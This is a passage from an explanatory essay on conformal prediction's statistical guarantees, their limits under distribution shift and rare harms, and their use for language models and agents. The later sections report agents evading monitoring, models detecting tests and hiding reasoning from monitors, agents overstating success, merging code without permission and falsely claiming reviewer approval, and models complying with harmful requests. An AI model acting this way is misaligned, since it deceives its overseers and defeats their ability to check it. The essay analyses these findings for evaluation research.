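The criticism is correct, but it applies more to how people advertise the method than to the method itself. Angelopoulos and Bates had already explained the variation, and in 2021 Angelopoulos pointed out that a stronger version accounts for an unlucky calibration set. If a user with 1,000 examples sets the threshold at the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st, coverage will be at least 90 per cent with a probability above 90 per cent. Kladny and colleagues also accept that their argument does not generally apply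 to Learn then Test, which limits this risk directly.

More calibration data solves this problem but doesn't help the group that never gets a correct set. With a million calibration examples, overall coverage would be almost exactly 90 per cent, but that group's coverage could still be zero.

### Partial repairs

The easiest fix is a better score. One such score, called adaptive prediction sets, ranks the classes from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true class. For the blurred photograph described earlier, with 0.48 on fox squirrel and 0.31 on grey fox, the score of grey fox is 0.79. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, adding classes until the total reached 90 per cent would give at least 90 per cent coverage for every input. Because they are not exactly right, calibration corrects the cut-off.

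This needs no extra data, and it reduces a known fault of the simpler score (one minus the probability of the true class), which tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. It also makes the sets larger on average. But the guarantee is still only marginal. How close coverage comes to 90 per cent for a particular input depends on the model's own probabilities, which Angelopoulos set out not to trust. Angelopoulos and colleagues say in their textbook that accurate models can lead to stronger kinds of coverage, but only under additional conditions.

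Calibrating separately for each group guarantees coverage within each group. The user divides the calibration set by, say, age band, computes a threshold for each band, and applies the threshold for the new patient's band. Coverage is then at least 1−α within every band, at any sample size. The groups must not overlap, and the user must know which one a new case belongs to.

Each group also needs its own calibration examples. If a group makes up 5 per cent of 1,000 examples, its threshold is set using about 50 of them, and by the Beta formula its coverage would typically fall between roughly 0.82 and 0.98. Dividing the data by age, sex and ethnicity at once would leave many groups with far fewer examples.

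Classes need a slightly different procedure, because the true class of a new case is unknown. The user computes a threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples, then tests each candidate answer against the threshold for its class. This can guarantee that 95 per cent of patients with cancer get a set that includes "cancer" and 95 per cent of healthy patients get a set that includes "normal". It also prevents the method from making all its errors on one class, a problem Angelopoulos warned about. At the 95 per cent level, each class needs at least 19 calibration examples, which may be hard to find for a rare disease.

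The guarantee also concerns how often the set includes a disease when the patient has it, whereas a doctor usually sees the set and has to judge how likely the disease is. If cancer is common among the patients tested, the 5 per cent of cancer patients whose sets omit cancer could make up a large share of the patients whose set contains only "normal".

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a method for overlapping groups. John Duchi explains the idea behind it in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025). If coverage averages 1−α under every weighting of the inputs, it is exactly 1−α at every input. Requiring this for every weighting is too demanding, so the user chooses a limited family of weightings. If the family includes a weighting that counts only the members of one group, coverage averages 1−α within that group.

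In the simplest case, the threshold for a new patient is a sum of numbers, one for each group the patient belongs to. The method fits these numbers to the calibration scores by quantile regression, which aims to put a chosen share of the scores below the threshold. It includes the new patient in the fit with a hypothetical score, and keeps the answers whose scores don't exceed the resulting threshold. With some added randomness, coverage is exactly 1−α in every listed group, averaged over calibration sets. The method sometimes needs a lot of computation for each new patient.

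Duchi studies a version that needs less computation because it fits the threshold only once, using just the calibration data. Its guarantee is approximate but holds, with high probability, for the calibration set the user has. Coverage in a group may fall short by an amount that depends on how common the group is and how many groups there are. Apart from logarithmic factors, keeping the same accuracy takes twice as much data if the group is half as common or if there are twice as many groups. Duchi shows that this rate is close to the best possible.

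*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends the approach to filtering doubtful claims out of a language model's answers, where reliability may vary by topic. Filtering strictly enough to meet a strong guarantee can also delete many accurate claims, so the method weakens the guarantee when necessary to keep the answer useful.

Angelopoulos's recent paper *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* offers a guarantee about something other than coverage. In it, he applies his stability theorem to COMPAS, a risk score that courts use in bail decisions and whose errors differ considerably by race. The data are arrest records from Broward County, Florida. He divided the 1-to-10 score by 10 and treated the result as a predicted probability of reoffending. He then used 1,000 of the 6,787 records to fit a correction for each of five overlapping groups: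 Black, White, Hispanic, male and female.

The correction is meant to make the average prediction in each group match the share of its members who reoffend. The theoretical bound on the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but for a group that makes up a tenth of the population, it is ten times as large as for the whole population. Over 100 resamplings, the correction removed nearly all the bias in every group. The estimated stability parameter was about 0.002, so the method needed almost no extra caution. Unlike the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, it also doesn't require a new fit for each case.

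The experiment was a fairly easy test, because Angelopoulos removed the rare groups, where the bound is weakest. The group labels are also redundant, since everyone left in the data has exactly one of three races and one of two sexes. The theorem as stated excludes redundant labels, although dropping one label would avoid the problem.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers Hispanic people and women but not Hispanic women as a separate group. The correction adds the same amount to every Hispanic woman's score, so it cannot help a judge tell which of them will reoffend.

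## Whether the guarantee holds in safety-critical use

Angelopoulos's examples of where AI must be trustworthy include hospitals, power plants and a car that must not hit a person. A guarantee applies there only if the builders can define the error in advance and check afterwards whether it happened. They also need calibration cases that are exchangeable with the cases the system will handle, and enough of them to support a very low error level. An error level of 10 per cent may be acceptable for a list of possible skin conditions, but not for a car's brakes.

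### When the data change

A distribution-free guarantee still assumes that the distribution stays the same between calibration and use. Hospitals buy new scanners and power plants age, so the assumption often fails. In her 2024 reply to Recht, Jessica Hullman asked whether people are still better off with a prediction set than with the model's top answer after a shift in the distribution has made the stated coverage wrong.

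Recht pointed out that acting on a prediction can change the data. If a system's warnings lead doctors to treat an infection earlier, fewer patients with the same early signs will become seriously ill, so the old calibration cases will no longer resemble the new ones. Hullman accepted this point for her example of a doctor who uses a model to diagnose a skin condition and can then order further monitoring.

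The problem is worse for a car, because pedestrians react to it within seconds. In 2023 Lars Lindemann and colleagues used conformal prediction to draw safety margins around the predicted positions of pedestrians, and planned a robot's path outside them. Their guarantee assumes that the robot does not affect the pedestrians' movements. Recordings of past drives have the same weakness, since they show how people behaved around a car that was driving differently.

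### Correcting for a known shift

Suppose a hospital calibrates its prediction sets on 1,000 scans, half from routine appointments and half from the emergency department. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 98 per cent of routine patients and 82 per cent of emergency patients, an average of 90 per cent. If emergency patients later make up 90 per cent of cases, overall coverage falls to 83.6 per cent, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

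Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2019, can repair this. It gives each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = (probability of input x in use) / (probability of input x in calibration)

Here routine scans get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and emergency scans 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The method adds the new case's weight to the total, as if its score were infinitely large. The threshold is the smallest score for which the scores at or below it carry at least a share 1−α of the total weight. With the right weights, coverage in use is at least 90 per cent again.

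Weighting makes the calibration data less informative. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted scans carry about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones, and a larger shift would lower that number. The hospital also has to know how the inputs have shifted. If it estimates the weights, the guarantee becomes approximate, and if a new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, weighting doesn't help. The method also assumes that the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same, but a new strain of a disease could change it. In this simple example, the hospital could instead set a separate threshold for each group of patients, which would work even if it didn't know the new mix.

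Angelopoulos and Bates treat gradual drift as a separate problem in their tutorial. One approach gives recent cases more weight than old ones. In 2023 Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved that the loss of coverage under this approach is limited by a weighted average of how far the old distributions are from the new one. The result explains when the approach should work, but users rarely know those distances, so they can't tell how much coverage they have lost.

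### Correcting the threshold as answers arrive

Online methods make no assumption about how the data change. They adjust the threshold after every case, depending on whether the last set contained the true answer. Gibbs and Candès introduced the idea in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error level. A closely related version adjusts the threshold q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

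Here err(t) is 1 if the set in round t omits the true answer and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each error raises the threshold by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and each success lowers it by 0.005.

Adding up the updates over T rounds and dividing by ηT gives

(average error rate) − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (ηT)

So the error rate can stray far from α only if the threshold itself travels far, and it can't. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold starts in that range. Once the threshold reaches 1, the set contains every answer, so no error can push it higher. Once it falls below 0, the set is empty, so the next round is an error and the threshold rises. It therefore stays between −ηα and 1 + η(1−α), a range of width 1+η, and

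|average error rate − α| ≤ (1+η) / (ηT)

With η = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the right side is 1.05/50 = 0.021, so the error rate must lie between 7.9 and 12.1 per cent.

This argument uses no probabilities and holds for every possible sequence of cases, including one that the user's own decisions have altered, so Recht's point about acting on predictions does not undermine it. But the user must learn the true answer after each round or soon afterwards. A weather forecaster does, while a hospital may learn it only for patients who have a biopsy, and doctors may use the prediction to decide who has one. If they biopsy only patients whose set includes cancer and record everyone else as a success, they never count the cancers that the sets omit. The threshold then keeps falling when it should rise, and the system misses more cancers.

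The bound also applies only to the long-run average. After a sudden change, the method in this example can make as many as 23 errors in a row before the threshold passes 1. That might not matter to an electricity company forecasting demand, but in a car a single error may cause a crash.

The bound also does not require informative sets. If the user sets η to 20, the update behaves much like Angelopoulos's example of a useless procedure. Starting from a threshold of 1, it soon settles into a cycle of nine complete sets and one empty one, whatever the model's scores are. Yet the bound for 1,000 rounds is about 0.001, twenty times tighter than before. A tighter guarantee on the error rate can therefore come with less informative sets, so a user has to check their size separately.

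To make online methods more useful, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani proposed conformal PID control in 2023. It is named after the proportional–integral–derivative controllers that engineers use to keep machines at a set temperature or speed. The proportional part is the update above, and the integral part responds to the accumulated excess of errors. A forecast of the next score replaces the derivative part, so the method can adjust before errors occur. On forecasts of US Covid-19 deaths four weeks ahead, it had better coverage than the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications.

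A fixed step size keeps the threshold moving even when the data are stable. In 2024 Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates showed that steps that shrink over time let the threshold settle when the data are stable, so that coverage is close to the target at each point in time as well as over the whole run. But small steps make the threshold respond more slowly if the data change later.

In 2025 Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani described a more general property called gradient equilibrium. A sequence of predictions has this property if the gradients of the loss, which show how a small adjustment would change the loss, average to zero over time. For the loss behind the threshold update, the gradient is α − err(t), so a zero average means an error rate of α. For squared error, the gradient is proportional to the prediction's error, so a zero average means the predictions are neither too high nor too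 low overall. The approach can therefore also remove bias from a black-box model under any shift, but it still needs the true answers.

### Rare harms

For the most serious harms in a power plant or a car, a tolerable error rate might be 1 in 10,000 or much lower. At 1 in 10,000, split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases before it can rule out even one possible answer.

With exactly 9,999 independent calibration cases, the threshold is the largest score among them. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but the system's true error rate has about a 37 per cent chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 cases.

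Direct testing also takes about 30,000 failure-free trials to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials on average. A system that fails at exactly that rate has a probability of 0.9999ⁿ of passing n independent trials without a failure, and this drops to 5 per cent at about n = 30,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,400 trials to show the same rate with the same confidence. The Hoeffding test, the simplest one used in Learn then Test, would need about 150 million failure-free trials, because it ignores the fact that the variance is small when errors are rare.

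The independence assumption is hard to satisfy in safety-critical use. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but 17 minutes of driving is too little to show that a car is safe. Consecutive frames show the same street, weather and people, so they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would. Dangerous situations are also rare in ordinary driving, and staging them on a test track changes the distribution.

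### Language models and agents

A language model can produce far too many possible answers for a prediction set to list them. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed removing doubtful claims from an answer instead. A person checks every claim in a set of calibration answers, and each answer's score is the highest confidence the system gave to any of its false claims. The usual recipe turns these scores into a threshold, and the system deletes from a new answer every claim whose confidence does not exceed it. With probability at least 1−α, the remaining answer contains no false claims. On factual questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee 80 to 90 per cent correctness while keeping most of the original output. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so here too the guarantee does not ensure that the answer is useful.

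A model can also give a few terrible answers even when its average is acceptable. Catherine Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore limited tail risk, such as the average toxicity of a model's worst answers. They did most of the scoring automatically and corrected it with human ratings, since the automatic scores may not match people's judgments of which answers are harmful.

Such methods can certify the rate of a defined and checkable error on inputs like those used for calibration. Even defining the error is difficult for agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. On 3 December 2026 Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena chose 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each model ran every request five times in an isolated environment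 without network access, and other models judged whether it had helped.

On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs, ranging from 3.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2 per cent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5 per cent of cases, a model took some action before refusing. A loss based only on the final reply would count those cases as safe.

When Arena counted a model as complying with a request if it did so in any of five attempts, average compliance rose to 28.8 per cent, and the MiniMax model's rose to 68.3 per cent. If that model's five runs had been independent, each with the same 44.2 per cent chance of compliance, its figure would have been about 95 per cent. Its compliance must therefore be concentrated on certain requests. This means that running 735 requests five times provides much less information than 3,675 independent trials, and that someone who finds a request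 that works can use it repeatedly.

A guarantee based on ordinary inputs does not extend to an attacker, who looks for the cases where the system fails. In Arena's test, models complied with 18.9 per cent of fraud requests and 11.6 per cent of cyberattack requests, so changing only the mix of requests would change the overall rate. An attacker can also keep rewording a request until it succeeds.

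A guarantee cannot cover harms that nobody has defined or a model's motives, because there is no loss to measure in either case. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. A low rate of recorded errors doesn't provide that guarantee, since a model that avoids errors because it shares its developers' aims could have the same record as one that avoids them because it expects to be caught.

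### Models that recognise a test

These two models would behave differently if the second could tell when nobody was checking. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

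One can infer from these findings how conformal prediction's guarantee could fail. The proof needs one fixed rule for scoring both calibration cases and live ones. A model that recognises calibration cases and answers them more carefully breaks this condition, because swapping a calibration case with a live one would then change the scores. Its calibration scores are too low, which makes the threshold too strict, so coverage in use falls below the promised level. Collecting more test cases doesn't fix this, because it only measures the model's behaviour in tests more precisely.

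The 96 per cent figure does not by itself prove such a breach. Reasoning about being evaluated need not change what a model does, and a model that does so equally often in tests and in live use could still produce exchangeable scores. The breach occurs when this reasoning is more common in tests and affects behaviour. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a model may give the answers evaluators expect when it detects a test. More realistic tool responses and data make tests harder to recognise. A more direct remedy is to draw the calibration cases at random from live use and label them afterwards, provided the model can't predict which ones reviewers will pick.

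### Measuring models in live use

Angelopoulos's company, Arena, collects evidence of this kind. It ranks agents, meaning models together with the software and tools around them, by how they perform in real work. Arena argues that tasks are becoming more varied and complex, so an evaluation has to expand as use does. Because the sessions come from people with real tasks, they contain fewer cues that a model is being tested, and new kinds of task enter the data as soon as people try them.

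In October 2026 Arena released an Alignment Index based on more than 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models, an average of about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model never misbehaved in 3,300 independent sessions, Arena could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its rate of misbehaviour was below about 1 in 1,100. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, Arena would need about nine times as many sessions for that model.

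An index also differs from a conformal guarantee because it estimates how often something happened in the sessions Arena recorded, without adjusting the system to keep that rate below a limit the user has chosen. Even a precise estimate applies only to similar users and tasks, so a hospital would still need its own cases. Arena can also change what it measures, as it did on 18 November 2026 when it updated the signals and definitions behind its agent rankings. With a conformal guarantee, the user fixes the loss before calibration.

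Selena Zhang and her team at the research organisation Transluce took a similar approach in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). They found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in about the same share. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it.

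If the 8,600 sessions were independent, sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points either way, small enough to show that such behaviour is uncommon but real. But conformal prediction would need more sessions than that to rule out any outcome at an error level of 1 in 10,000. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives confidence intervals but warns against comparing models, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data.
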